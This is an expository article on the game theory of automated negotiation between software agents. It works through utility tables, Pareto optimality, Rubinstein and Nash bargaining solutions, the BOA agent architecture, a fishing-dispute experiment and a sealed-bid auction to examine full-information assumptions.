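# Full-information assumptions in the game theory of automated negotiation, and perfect opponent models as benchmarks

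## Two programs negotiating: the basic terms and a worked example

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science that studies programs, called agents, that bargain on behalf of people or organisations. An agent might agree the terms of a purchase with a supplier's agent, or fix a meeting time with the agents of several colleagues. Much of the field's theory comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Game theorists have worked out exact solutions to many bargaining problems, but the best-known solutions assume full information, which economists call complete information. This means that both agents know how much every possible deal is worth to each of them, and what each of them receives if the talks fail. Working agents seldom have this knowledge. In this literature, an agent "knows" something when its code has access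 to the information, and usually the code has access only to its own side's preferences.

### Issues, offers and utilities

Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, divide the subject into the rules of interaction, the issues (the matters to settle), and the reasoning each agent uses to decide its moves. They describe negotiation as a search through a space of possible agreements, in which each issue is a dimension. An offer is a complete proposed deal, with one option chosen for every issue, and corresponds to a point in that space.

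Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating two issues, price and delivery. The price can be low, middle or high, and the delivery can be fast, normal or slow. These options allow nine possible offers, few enough to list. The number multiplies with each new issue, so ten issues with five options each would allow almost ten million offers.

A utility function gives the value of each offer to one agent, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest common kind is additive. The agent scores the options on each issue separately, gives each issue a weight, and adds up the weighted scores:

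$$u(\omega) = w_1 v_1(\omega_1) + w_2 v_2(\omega_2)$$

Here $\omega$ is an offer, $\omega_1$ is its price and $\omega_2$ its delivery, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the scores, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ sum to 1. Adding the scores this way assumes that the value of one issue does not depend on the outcome of another. For example, no such sum can represent a buyer who cares a great deal about fast delivery when the price is high and not at all when it is low.

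The buyer in the example scores low, middle and high prices at 1, 0.5 and 0, and fast, normal and slow delivery at 1, 0.5 and 0. Its weights are 0.7 for price and 0.3 for delivery. The seller scores the same options at 0, 0.5 and 1, with weights of 0.3 for price and 0.7 for delivery. The two sides therefore prefer opposite options on both issues, but price carries more weight for the buyer and delivery for the seller. For a low price with slow delivery, the buyer gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and the seller gets 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

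Each agent also has a reservation value, the utility it receives if the two agents reach no agreement. The buyer may have another supplier, for instance, and the seller another customer. In the example, both reservation values are 0.3.

| Offer (price-delivery) | Buyer | Seller | Pareto-optimal | Individually rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low-fast | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| low-normal | 0.85 | 0.35 | yes | yes |
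| low-slow | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| middle-fast | 0.65 | 0.15 | no | no |
| middle-normal | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| middle-slow | 0.35 | 0.85 | yes | yes |
| high-fast | 0.3 | 0.3 | no | no |
| high-normal | 0.15 | 0.65 | no | no |
| high-slow | 0 | 1 | yes | no |

An offer is Pareto-optimal when no other offer is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. Middle-normal is not Pareto-optimal, because low-slow gives both agents 0.7 instead of 0.5. Low-fast is Pareto-optimal, because any change that helps the seller hurts the buyer. Since low-fast gives the seller nothing, it also shows that a Pareto-optimal offer can be unfair.

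An offer is individually rational when it gives each agent more than its reservation value. High-fast gives both agents exactly 0.3, the same as no deal, so it fails. Four offers pass, and three of them are also Pareto-optimal: low-normal, low-slow and middle-slow. Of these, the buyer does best under low-normal and the seller under middle-slow, and most of the bargaining is over where to settle between those two.

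### Taking turns

The protocol is the set of rules the agents follow. Under the alternating offers protocol, the agents take turns either accepting the last offer or making a new one, until they agree or reach a deadline. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes this protocol as the standard for bilateral (two-party) negotiation, and notes that an extension, the stacked alternating offers protocol, is the most widely adopted when more than two agents take part.

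Experiments usually add some details. In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020), for example, an agent may also walk away on its turn, and the deadline falls after 60 seconds, rescaled so that time runs from 0 to 1. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues point out in their 2015 survey, *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, that agents may exchange thousands of offers in less than a minute, while human negotiators may exchange as few as ten in a session. Some experiments also discount utility, so that the same deal is worth less the later it comes. The table above gives utilities before any discount.

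A strategy is a rule that fixes what an agent does for every way the talks could have gone so far. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. For example, in the ultimatum game, the buyer makes one offer, the seller accepts or refuses, and the talks end. Suppose the seller accepts any offer that gives it more than 0.3, and the buyer offers low-normal. The seller accepts and gets 0.35, whereas refusing would leave it with 0.3. The buyer gets 0.85, and the seller would refuse low-fast, the only offer the buyer likes better. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

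There is another equilibrium, in which the seller's rule is to accept only offers worth at least 0.7 to it and the buyer offers low-slow. Neither gains by changing alone, because the buyer gets 0.3 if it asks for more and the seller gets 0.3 if it refuses. This equilibrium rests on a threat, since the seller's rule would have it turn down 0.35 and take 0.3 if the buyer ever offered low-normal. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not exclude such threats, so it can allow several outcomes even in a game with one move each. Checking either equilibrium also requires both utility columns of the table, and a real buyer has only one of them.

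### The three parts of an agent

Most negotiating agents do three separate jobs, and it helps to keep them apart. *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, by Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues, names the three parts and specifies the inputs and outputs of each. The design is called the BOA architecture, after the initials of bidding strategy, opponent model and acceptance condition (here, the acceptance strategy).

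- The bidding strategy takes the record of the talks so far and produces the next offer. It decides how far to concede and when.
- The opponent model takes the same record and a set of possible offers, and returns an estimate of how much each offer is worth to the other side.
- The acceptance strategy takes the record and the offer that the agent is about to send, and decides whether to send it or to accept the opponent's last offer instead.

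Each time an offer arrives, the agent records it and updates the opponent model. The bidding strategy then collects a set of offers that are about equally good for the agent and uses the opponent model to pick one. Only then does the acceptance strategy decide whether to accept the opponent's offer. This step comes last because many acceptance strategies compare that offer with the one the agent would send next.

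Suppose the seller has proposed middle-slow, which is worth 0.35 to the buyer, and the buyer's bidding strategy is aiming for a utility of roughly 0.65 to 0.7. Two offers fall in that range, low-slow and middle-fast. A good opponent model will rate low-slow far higher for the seller, so the bidding strategy picks it. The acceptance strategy compares the 0.35 on offer with the 0.7 the buyer would get from low-slow, so the buyer's agent rejects middle-slow and proposes low-slow. If the seller's agent uses the same kind of acceptance strategy and its own next offer would be worth 0.7 or less to the seller, it accepts, and each side gets 0.7.

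An opponent model can estimate other things too, such as the opponent's reservation value or its next move, but Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues concentrate on preferences because most available models estimate those. To see whether real agents fit the scheme, they examined 21 entrants from the 2010 to 2012 rounds of the International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly tournament for such programs. Most of the agents fitted, though their code had to be rewritten to make the parts interchangeable. The rewritten parts run on Genius, a software platform for negotiation experiments. Newcomers can also run simulations with the Python framework that accompanies de Jonge's open textbook, *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025), which reached version 0.7 in November 2026.

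Separating an agent's parts makes them easier to test. As Baarslag and colleagues observe, an agent may predict its opponent's preferences very well and still score badly because it concedes far too quickly. Its tournament average would then be a poor measure of its opponent model. With interchangeable parts, a tester can keep the bidding and acceptance strategies fixed, swap only the model, and attribute any change in the results to the swap. The size of the change still depends on the strategies that were kept fixed. If the bidding strategy rarely has two offers of similar value to the agent to choose between, even an excellent model will have little effect.

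### What each side knows

In the usual experimental setting, the protocol and the list of issues and options are common knowledge, meaning that both agents know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Each agent's utility function is private. In the example, the buyer knows the nine possible offers, its own column of the table and its own reservation value of 0.3, but not the seller's column or reservation value. It can rule out the three offers that give it 0.3 or less. The seller would be better off with four of the remaining six than with no deal, but the buyer cannot tell which.

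This is incomplete information, meaning that at least one agent does not know some part of the game itself. In *Automated Negotiations*, a review of agents that bargain with people, Lin and Kraus count full information among the common research assumptions that do not necessarily hold in real negotiations with humans. Imperfect information instead means that an agent cannot observe everything that has happened during play, as in a card game where players draw cards face down. Under the alternating offers protocol, both agents see every offer, so the buyer and the seller have perfect information about the moves but incomplete information about what the moves are worth.

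Baarslag and colleagues, in their survey, give the usual reason that agents do not simply exchange their utility functions, which is that sharing could benefit both sides but a negotiator that reveals its preferences invites exploitation. In the table, if the buyer discloses its whole column and its reservation value, the seller learns that the buyer is better off with middle-slow than with no deal. The seller can then hold out for middle-slow, which gives the seller 0.85 and could leave the buyer with 0.35, half of what low-slow would have given it. Some protocols do require a little disclosure. The monotonic concession protocol, a variant of alternating offers, requires the agents to reveal something about their preference order on each issue at the start, and then to make only offers that are successively worse for themselves.

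If the programs don't disclose their preferences, most of the evidence about those preferences comes from their moves. The buyer learns little from a bare refusal. If the seller turns down middle-fast, the buyer cannot tell whether the price was too low or the delivery too fast, or how close the two sides are to a deal. Jennings and colleagues make this point about any negotiation in which agents can only accept or reject, and explain that a counter-offer is more useful because it marks out a region that the other side finds acceptable. A seller that keeps asking for slow delivery while varying its price reveals how it weighs the two issues, and several kinds of learning methods can estimate those weights from the record of offers.

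### What ignorance costs

The buyer choosing between low-slow and middle-fast values them almost equally, at 0.7 and 0.65. The seller values them at 0.7 and 0.15, and 0.15 is less than it gets from no deal. If the buyer treats the two as interchangeable and tosses a coin, half the time it will offer middle-fast, which the seller will reject. Early in a session with thousands of offers, this wastes one turn, which hardly matters. On the last turn before the deadline, it can lose the deal. If the seller accepts anything above its reservation value, the buyer can then expect 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, where 0.3 is its value for no deal. A buyer that knew the seller's values could have had at least 0.7.

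A buyer with no model of the seller can send whichever offer is better for itself, which here is low-slow, and that works for these numbers. A buyer with a bad model does worse. Suppose it assumes that the seller's interests are exactly opposed to its own, so that an offer worth $u$ to the buyer is worth $1-u$ to the seller. It then estimates the seller's utility at 0.3 for low-slow and 0.35 for middle-fast, and proposes middle-fast because it expects the seller to prefer it. That offer is worth 0.05 less to the buyer than low-slow, and the seller must refuse it.

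Compromise can also produce a poor deal. Two agents that meet halfway on both issues agree on middle-normal and get 0.5 each, when low-slow would have given each of them 0.7. They lose value because they treat the issues as equally important to both sides, and neither agent can detect the loss from its own column alone.

An agent can use knowledge of the other side to find deals that are better for both or to take a larger share for itself. Moving from middle-normal to low-slow makes both agents better off by 0.2. Moving from low-slow to low-normal gives the buyer another 0.15 and takes 0.35 from the seller, and a buyer that knows the seller's reservation value knows that the seller would still gain by accepting. An average score for one agent mixes the two effects.

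These calculations all required both columns of the table. Neither agent has both, but the researcher running the experiment does, usually because they wrote or chose the two utility functions. The researcher can therefore calculate which deals were Pareto-optimal, apply a bargaining solution (a rule that picks one offer from the two utility functions and reservation values), or give one agent the other's true utility function in place of an estimate and measure how much better it does. The results could be treated as the best any agent could have achieved, and real agents scored by how far they fall short. Whether that is justified depends on what results computed with full information can show about agents that negotiate without it.

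## Why game-theoretic solutions assume that preferences are known

A game-theoretic solution to bargaining predicts the deal that two agents will reach when each does as well as it can against the other. To do as well as it can, an agent has to work out how the other will respond to each offer, which depends on the other's preferences. The calculation therefore needs full information from the start, and relies on it more with each further turn of the negotiation.

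### Knowing, and knowing that the other knows

A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the agent more, given what its opponent will do. Suppose that in the ultimatum game the seller accepts any offer above its reservation value. To find its best response, which is to offer low-normal, the buyer must know what each offer and no deal are worth to the seller. The seller needs no information about the buyer, because it only compares the offer with its own reservation value.

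With one more turn, the seller makes the first offer, and if the buyer refuses, the buyer makes the last one. Suppose delay slightly lowers both sides' payoffs. On the first turn, the buyer will accept any offer about as good as what it expects from the last turn, so the seller has to work out what the buyer expects. A buyer that knows the seller's values expects 0.85, so the seller does best to offer low-normal immediately, which gives the seller 0.35.

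Suppose instead that each agent knows both columns of the table and both reservation values, but the seller wrongly believes the buyer thinks the seller's reservation value is 0.5. A buyer with that belief would plan to offer low-slow on the last turn and would accept 0.7 now, so the seller proposes low-slow. The real buyer knows it can get 0.85 by waiting, so it refuses, and the two agree on low-normal one turn late. Both agents knew each other's preferences, but the seller's mistake about what the buyer knew still delayed the agreement.

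A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the example the preferences were mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, which was enough to spoil the seller's prediction. A third turn would add another layer, because the first mover would have to know what the other agent knows about the first mover's knowledge. If the talks have no fixed last turn, the layers have no natural end, so theorists assume common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* entry, this endless hierarchy is the standard analysis, though some theorists use weaker notions, such as approximate common knowledge, where the strict kind seems impossible.

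*Scientific Approaches and Techniques for Negotiation* (Gerding, van Bragt and La Poutré, 2000) explains that game theorists usually assume common knowledge of the rules, preferences and beliefs, as well as full rationality. A fully rational player maximises its expected payoff, forgets nothing, and can reason to any depth about what others think ("I think that he thinks that I think").

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) proves that two players' conjectures, meaning their beliefs about what the other will do, form a Nash equilibrium if there is mutual knowledge of both payoff functions, both players' rationality, and the conjectures themselves. This is less than theorists once supposed necessary. Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that the model itself must be common knowledge, since otherwise the analysis is incoherent, but he withdrew that claim in the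 1995 paper.

This does little to help an agent that doesn't know its opponent's utility function. Both payoff functions must still be mutually known, and the agent must also know what its opponent expects it to do. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer could know this by knowing the statistics on customers' bargaining that the salesman relies on, though they do not want to make too much of the story. Their theorem also concerns Nash equilibrium, and even the ultimatum game has more than one Nash equilibrium, so predicting a single outcome requires a stricter solution concept and stronger assumptions.

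### Rubinstein's model of alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) gives the best-known single prediction. Two agents split a sum of 1 by alternating offers, with no deadline. In the version used here, a share $x$ agreed after $t$ refusals gives an agent utility $x d^t$, where $d$ is that agent's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. An agent with $d = 0.9$ values a share of 0.5 on the next turn the same as a share of 0.45 now. A higher discount factor means a more patient agent.

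Almost any split can be a Nash equilibrium of this game, because one agent can insist on a share and the other can do no better than give in. Rubinstein requires a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point the talks could reach, even those they never do. This rules out threats an agent would not carry out, such as the seller's in the ultimatum game.

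Ingolf Ståhl analysed negotiations with a fixed number of turns before Rubinstein. Suppose agent 1 has a discount factor of 0.9, agent 2 has one of 0.8, and agent 1 makes the last offer on turn 3. If agent 2 rejects it, both get nothing.

- On turn 3, agent 1 can claim the whole sum, since agent 2 gets nothing by refusing.
- On turn 2, agent 2 must offer agent 1 as much as waiting is worth to it, which is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Agent 2 keeps 0.1.
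- On turn 1, agent 1 must offer agent 2 as much as waiting is worth to it, which is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Agent 1 keeps 0.92.

Agent 1 keeps 0.862 with five turns and 0.821 with seven. The advantage of moving last shrinks as the number of turns grows.

If there is no last turn, turn 3 looks exactly like turn 1. The same agent proposes, the sum is the same, and the same endless sequence of turns lies ahead. So if agent 1 can claim $x$ on turn 3, it can claim $x$ on turn 1 as well. On turn 2, agent 2 must leave agent 1 a share of $d_1 x$ and keeps $1 - d_1 x$. On turn 1, agent 1 must leave agent 2 a share of $d_2(1 - d_1 x)$. Therefore

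$$x = 1 - d_2(1 - d_1 x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1 - d_2}{1 - d_1 d_2}.$$

Agent 1 claims this share, and agent 2 accepts on the first turn. With discount factors of 0.9 for agent 1 and 0.8 for agent 2, the share is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714, which is the limit of the sequence 0.92, 0.862, 0.821, and so on.

This derivation takes for granted that $x$ has only one possible value. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, set out a proof of that by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let $m_1$ be the least that agent 1 gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when it proposes first, and $M_2$ the most that agent 2 gets when it proposes first. By refusing, agent 2 can expect at most $d_2 M_2$, so agent 1 can be sure of at least $1 - d_2 M_2$. Agent 1 in turn can always get $d_1 m_1$ by refusing, so $M_2$ is at most $1 - d_1 m_1$. Together these give

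$$m_1 \ge 1 - d_2(1 - d_1 m_1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_1 \ge \frac{1 - d_2}{1 - d_1 d_2}.$$

The same argument with "least" and "most" exchanged shows that agent 1's highest share cannot exceed this number. Agent 1's lowest and highest shares are therefore equal, so there is only one outcome.

Agent 1's claim depends on $d_2$, because agent 1 must know the smallest share agent 2 will accept. That share depends on $d_1$, because agent 2's prospects after a refusal depend on how impatient agent 1 is. Agent 1 must therefore know that agent 2 knows $d_1$, and so on.

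Splitting a sum is the easy case, since whatever one agent gains the other loses. For other bargaining problems, Binmore and colleagues replace $1 - x$ with a function that gives the highest utility available to agent 2 for each utility of agent 1. This function describes the Pareto-optimal deals, and computing it requires both utility functions. In a negotiation over price and delivery, each agent would need to know both agents' utilities for every combination of the two, as well as the other's discount factor.

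### What a wrong belief does

Suppose agent 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and believes that agent 2's is 0.8. Agent 1 claims a share of 0.714 and offers agent 2 the remaining 0.286. If agent 2's discount factor is really 0.9, the formula gives the proposer a share of 0.1/0.19, or 0.526. Agent 2 can expect that share on the next turn, and it is worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 to agent 2 now, so agent 2 refuses the offer of 0.286.

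The table shows four combinations. In the third row, agent 1 learns the true value from the refusal, and the two agents agree on the next turn.

| Agent 1 believes $d_2$ is | $d_2$ really is | Offer to agent 2 | Response | Value to agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.286 | accepts | 0.714 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.474 | accepts | 0.526 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.286 | refuses | 0.426 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.474 | accepts | 0.526 |

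An agent that underrates its opponent's patience loses a turn. In this example the whole loss falls on agent 1, which ends up with 0.426 when a correct offer would have brought it 0.526. An agent that overrates its opponent's patience gets a deal at once, but with 0.526 instead of 0.714, and it has no sign that it gave away 0.188.

Agent 2 should refuse 0.286 even if agent 1 never corrects its belief. With its belief unchanged, agent 1 would accept 0.9 × 0.714 = 0.643 on the next turn. Agent 2 would then keep 0.357, worth 0.321 to it now. Agent 1's 0.643 is worth 0.579 after discounting for the delay, which is more than the 0.526 it could get with correct information, because agent 2 does best to concede to an opponent that it knows will not learn. A rational agent 1 would correct its belief, though, since an opponent with a discount factor of 0.8 would have accepted 0.286, and the refusal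 shows that the belief was false.

### Nash's question

John Nash made the same assumption three decades earlier without modelling any offers. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) assumes that the two parties are highly rational, equal in bargaining skill and able to compare their own desires accurately, and that each has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Nash defined a solution as the amount of satisfaction each party should expect from the opportunity to bargain. He set out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that the only rule that meets them is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over no deal.

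Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash specifies how much each person values every object. Bill values his first four objects at 2 each and the box at 4, while Jack values the same five at 4, 2, 1, 2 and 1. In the solution, Bill keeps only the box, Jack keeps only the hat, and they trade everything else. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill could not have worked this out from his own values alone, because he values the pen at 10 but would also need to know that Jack values it at 1.

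Nash asked what two rational people would regard as a fair bargain. They must know both columns, because they cannot agree that a bargain is fair to both without knowing what it is worth to each. Nash's conditions do not cover how Bill might find out Jack's tastes. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, later generalised Nash's solution to parties with private information.

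The two approaches support each other. Binmore and colleagues consider alternating offers in which each refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks for good. As that risk shrinks towards zero, the subgame-perfect equilibrium approaches Nash's solution. This convergence is good evidence that Nash's rule describes more than a preference for fairness, but it is not evidence that the rule works when preferences are private, because both approaches assume that preferences are known.

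### The case for the assumption

The first benefit of assuming that preferences are known is a definite answer. Before Nash, economists generally thought that the outcome of bargaining depended on an ill-defined "bargaining ability", and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, held that it depended on psychological factors that their theory did not model. In Rubinstein's formula, the outcome depends on only two numbers.

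With full information, a theorist can also study bargaining power separately from ignorance. In Rubinstein's model, the proposer's share falls from 0.714 to 0.526 when the responder's discount factor rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and only the responder's greater patience can explain the change. Binmore and colleagues report a result for two agents with the same discount factor, either of which may leave for a deal elsewhere after refusing an offer. If the discount factor is 0.9, an alternative worth 0.3 to the responder has no effect on the split, because the responder already gets 0.474 and would never leave for less. An alternative worth 0.5 forces the proposer to offer 0.5. If the agents were also unsure of each other's alternatives, a theorist could not tell from a poor outcome alone whether an agent had a weak position or had guessed badly.

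The third benefit is mathematical convenience. With private information on both sides, the set of equilibria is usually large and complicated, and in some of them the agents delay agreement for many rounds.

Full information does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, however, and Binmore and colleagues list several exceptions. If each turn costs both agents the same fixed amount, there are many equilibria, some with delay. If the agents can split a dollar only into whole cents and both discount factors are above 0.99, every possible split is an equilibrium outcome. With three agents and discount factors of at least a half, any split of the sum can be an equilibrium. The whole-cents case should worry anyone who builds negotiating programs, because programs choose from a finite list of offers and exchange them so fast that one turn of delay barely reduces the value of a deal. Unless a deadline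 or some other rule supplies a last turn, they are close to the conditions in which every split is an equilibrium outcome.

Binmore and colleagues expect the theory to be of no more than background interest to people who write practical bargaining manuals, and they leave out the question of how bargainers find out which deals are possible.

### Objections from the builders of agents

Jennings and colleagues object that game theorists often treat the space of possible deals and the value of each deal as fully known. Even if an agent knew both sides' values, it would still have to find the solution. They compare this problem with chess, which has a solution that nobody has been able to calculate. They also doubt that people can state their own preferences consistently enough to give a program a utility function, especially when a negotiation covers several issues.

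Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, direct the criticism at Rubinstein's model. They note that researchers had applied it to automated negotiation because it has a unique solution with immediate agreement, but object that uncertainty is endemic in most realistic applications. In their own model, agents bargain over a price. Each knows two possible values for its opponent's reservation price and two for the opponent's deadline, with a probability for each value, but does not know the opponent's discount factor or exact strategy.

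*Applying Game Theory to Automated Negotiation* (Binmore and Vulkan, 1997) partly answers the objection that game theory's assumptions are unrealistic. Binmore and Vulkan were working with the developers of ADEPT, a system in which agents represented departments of British Telecom and negotiated prices and deadlines for services. The agents used rules of thumb taken from human negotiators. Binmore and Vulkan warned that a newcomer could write an agent to exploit such rules, and that only equilibrium strategies are safe from this. An agent whose designer ignores game theory because its assumptions are unrealistic may therefore lose to one whose designer uses it.

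They largely agree with the critics about information. In their model, generally only the agent itself knows its reservation value, deadline and cost of delay. They therefore assume that the probabilities of the possible values are common knowledge, a device that John Harsanyi introduced. They call this a short cut. Without it, each agent would have to learn the probabilities by watching others, then estimate what its opponent had learned, and so on. With it, agents don't need each other's exact values, but the probabilities must still be common knowledge.

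Binmore and Vulkan also show that full information can decide who wins. A seller who knows the buyer's deadline and the most the buyer would pay can wait until the deadline and demand slightly less than that maximum, and a rational buyer will pay. For this reason, they think it dangerous to end talks at a fixed time that the agents know, and they suggest a random stopping time instead. A tester who gives such facts to one agent therefore improves its bargaining position as well as its forecasts.

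Private information brings back the problem of many equilibria, but they argue that software makes matters easier. The system can sometimes pick an equilibrium for the agents, designers can change the rules to remove difficulties, and a computer can search for equilibria when analysis fails. Theorists also struggle to say what a rational person would conclude from an irrational move, but with a program they can start from an explicit model of the player. These points are persuasive for a system like ADEPT, where one company sets the rules, but less so for an open market, where rival firms write the agents and may have no shared source for the probabilities.

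Jennings and colleagues also think game theory has much to offer wherever designers can describe the parties' preferences and possible strategies. Heuristic methods, which search for good deals without examining every possibility, often miss the best ones. Developers can also rarely predict how heuristic agents will behave, so they have to test them extensively. A full-information solution can serve as a benchmark for those tests, even where no agent could calculate it.

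### The fishing dispute

In *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations*, Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues (2008) built an agent for a setting where full information did hold. They based it on a 1995 dispute in which a Canadian patrol vessel seized a Spanish trawler fishing for turbot near Canadian waters. Two players, representing Canada and Spain, negotiate the total catch, from 1 to 54 tons, along with Canadian subsidies for removing Spanish ships, cuts in pollution by the Spanish fleet, and trade sanctions. Either side can opt out by using military force, with uncertain results, and if the deadline passes the status quo stands.

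The rules fixed how many points each country received for each outcome. Canada lost 5 points and Spain gained 10 for each extra ton in the agreed catch and for each period of delay, so delay favored Spain.

The agent computed a subgame-perfect equilibrium by working backwards from the deadline. In the last period before the deadline, an agent offers the deal it likes best among those that both sides prefer to the status quo and to opting out. In each earlier period, a deal must also give each side at least what it can expect by waiting. Every step uses both countries' points.

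This strategy failed against people. In preliminary experiments the human negotiators became frustrated, and the talks often ended with no agreement. People did not follow the equilibrium, even though the players had full information and the equilibrium was quick to find. Kraus and colleagues then added heuristics. The agent opened with a more demanding offer than its target, accepted deals slightly below the target, assumed that people keep their promises, and opted out first if it predicted that its opponent was about to.

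They tested the revised agent on computer science students at Bar-Ilan University, who could earn extra marks for a high score. In 15 runs two people played each other, in 14 the agent played Spain against a person, and in 16 it played Canada. As Spain, the agent averaged 808 points over all runs, against 669 for people in that role, a statistically significant difference. As Canada, it averaged 554 against 595 for people, a difference that was not significant. In a further 48 runs at the University of Maryland, the agent always played Spain. When those talks ended in agreement, it averaged 848 points, almost the same as its 845 at Bar-Ilan.

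Subsidising the removal of 20 ships was the best option for both countries, giving Canada 45 points and Spain 100. Pairs of people agreed on an average of only 13.5 ships, so both sides missed out on points even with full information. In every agreement that involved the agent, Canada subsidised all 20. This helps explain why the two sides' combined score in agreements averaged 1,440 when the agent took part and 1,336 when it did not.

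The agent's weaker result as Canada had a different cause. People playing Spain against other people had accepted an average catch of 23.6 tons. When the agent played Canada, the average was 31.2 tons, and the extra 7.6 tons lowered Canada's score by 38 points. The agent had calculated what a rational Spain would hold out for, but the students would have settled for less. Kraus and colleagues conclude that the agent could have done better. It had its opponent's exact utility function and still misjudged them, because the function gives the value of each deal to a player but doesn't show which deals that player will accept.

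The experiment therefore only weakly supports equilibrium play under full information, because the version that did well added heuristics to the equilibrium strategy, and no run isolated the contribution of either part. Kraus and colleagues left the case of incomplete information to future work. In that case, an agent would have to revise its beliefs about its opponent's utilities during the negotiation.

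## Bargaining theory when preferences are private

A buyer that does not know the seller's reservation value cannot reason backwards from the seller's response, because it cannot predict that response. In papers published in 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to make this reasoning possible by replacing the unknown value with known probabilities for the values it could take. Most later theory of bargaining with private preferences uses his method, including the proof that two self-interested traders must sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both.

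### Types and common priors

Harsanyi gave each player a type, which represents everything the player knows privately, such as its utility function, reservation value or deadline. Before the negotiation begins, chance draws each player's type from a probability distribution called the prior. Gerding and colleagues describe this as transforming a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information. Both players know the whole game, including the prior, but each sees only its own type. A strategy specifies what a player does for each type it could have. Strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when every type does as well as it can on average, given the prior and the other player's strategy.

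In the ultimatum game over price and delivery, suppose the seller's reservation value is either 0.3 or 0.5, and the buyer assigns probability $p$ to 0.3. If the buyer offers low-normal, worth 0.85 to itself and 0.35 to the seller, only a seller with the lower value accepts, so the buyer expects $0.85p + 0.3(1-p)$. If it offers low-slow, both types accept and it gets 0.7 for certain. Low-normal is better only if $p$ is above 8/11, or about 0.73.

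The buyer can now choose without knowing the seller's reservation value, as long as it has $p$. But suppose that the seller makes an offer first and the buyer makes the last one. The seller has to work out what the buyer expects from waiting, which is 0.74 if $p$ is 0.8 and 0.7 if $p$ is 0.6. A seller that believes the buyer's $p$ is 0.6 will open with low-slow, and a buyer whose $p$ is 0.8 will refuse it if it loses little by waiting. So the seller needs to know $p$, the buyer needs to know what the seller takes $p$ to be, and so on, which is the same regress that arose over preferences.

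Harsanyi stopped the regress of beliefs about beliefs by assuming that the prior is common knowledge, and Binmore and Vulkan take the same short cut. The assumption requires the agents to agree exactly on how likely each preference is and to know that they agree.

In *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (1987), the economist Robert Wilson wrote that he thought game theory was good at analysing trading rules, which are common knowledge among traders, but deficient when it assumes that one trader's probability estimates about another are common knowledge too. He expected the theory to become realistic only through repeated weakening of such assumptions, a view economists now call the Wilson doctrine. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2004) make the same point about programs in *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation*. An agent learns about its opponent mainly from earlier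 encounters, which the opponent may not have seen, so its beliefs are also private.

### A sealed-bid auction with one buyer and one seller

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) applies Harsanyi's approach to a simple protocol. The buyer and seller of a single item each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices, and otherwise they don't trade.

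In the standard example, the item is worth $v$ to the buyer and $c$ to the seller. Both values are private and drawn independently from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. A trade creates a total gain of $v - c$, so with full information the two would trade whenever $v$ is greater than $c$.

Honest bids are not an equilibrium. If the seller always asked exactly $c$, the buyer's best bid would be $2v/3$, because a lower bid reduces the price in every trade that still goes through. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than its cost. To find an equilibrium, suppose that the seller asks $2c/3 + 1/4$, so that its asks spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid $b$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, it wins extra trades with probability $\tfrac{3}{2}\varepsilon$, each worth $v - b$ to it. It also pays $\varepsilon/2$ more in the trades it would have made anyway, which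 have probability $\tfrac{3}{2}(b - \tfrac14)$. At the best bid, the gain and the cost are equal:

$$v - b = \tfrac12\left(b - \tfrac14\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \tfrac23 v + \tfrac1{12}.$$

These bids run from 1/12 to 3/4. The same calculation for a seller facing them gives

$$a - c = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac34 - a\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \tfrac23 c + \tfrac14,$$

which is the ask that the buyer assumed. Each rule is a best response to the other, so together they form an equilibrium.

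If the buyer's value is 0.7 and the seller's cost is 0.4, the bid is 0.55 and the ask about 0.517, and they trade at about 0.533. If the buyer's value is 0.6 instead, the bid falls to about 0.483 and they don't trade, although a deal at 0.5 would have given each side a gain of 0.1. In general, the bid reaches the ask only when $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4.

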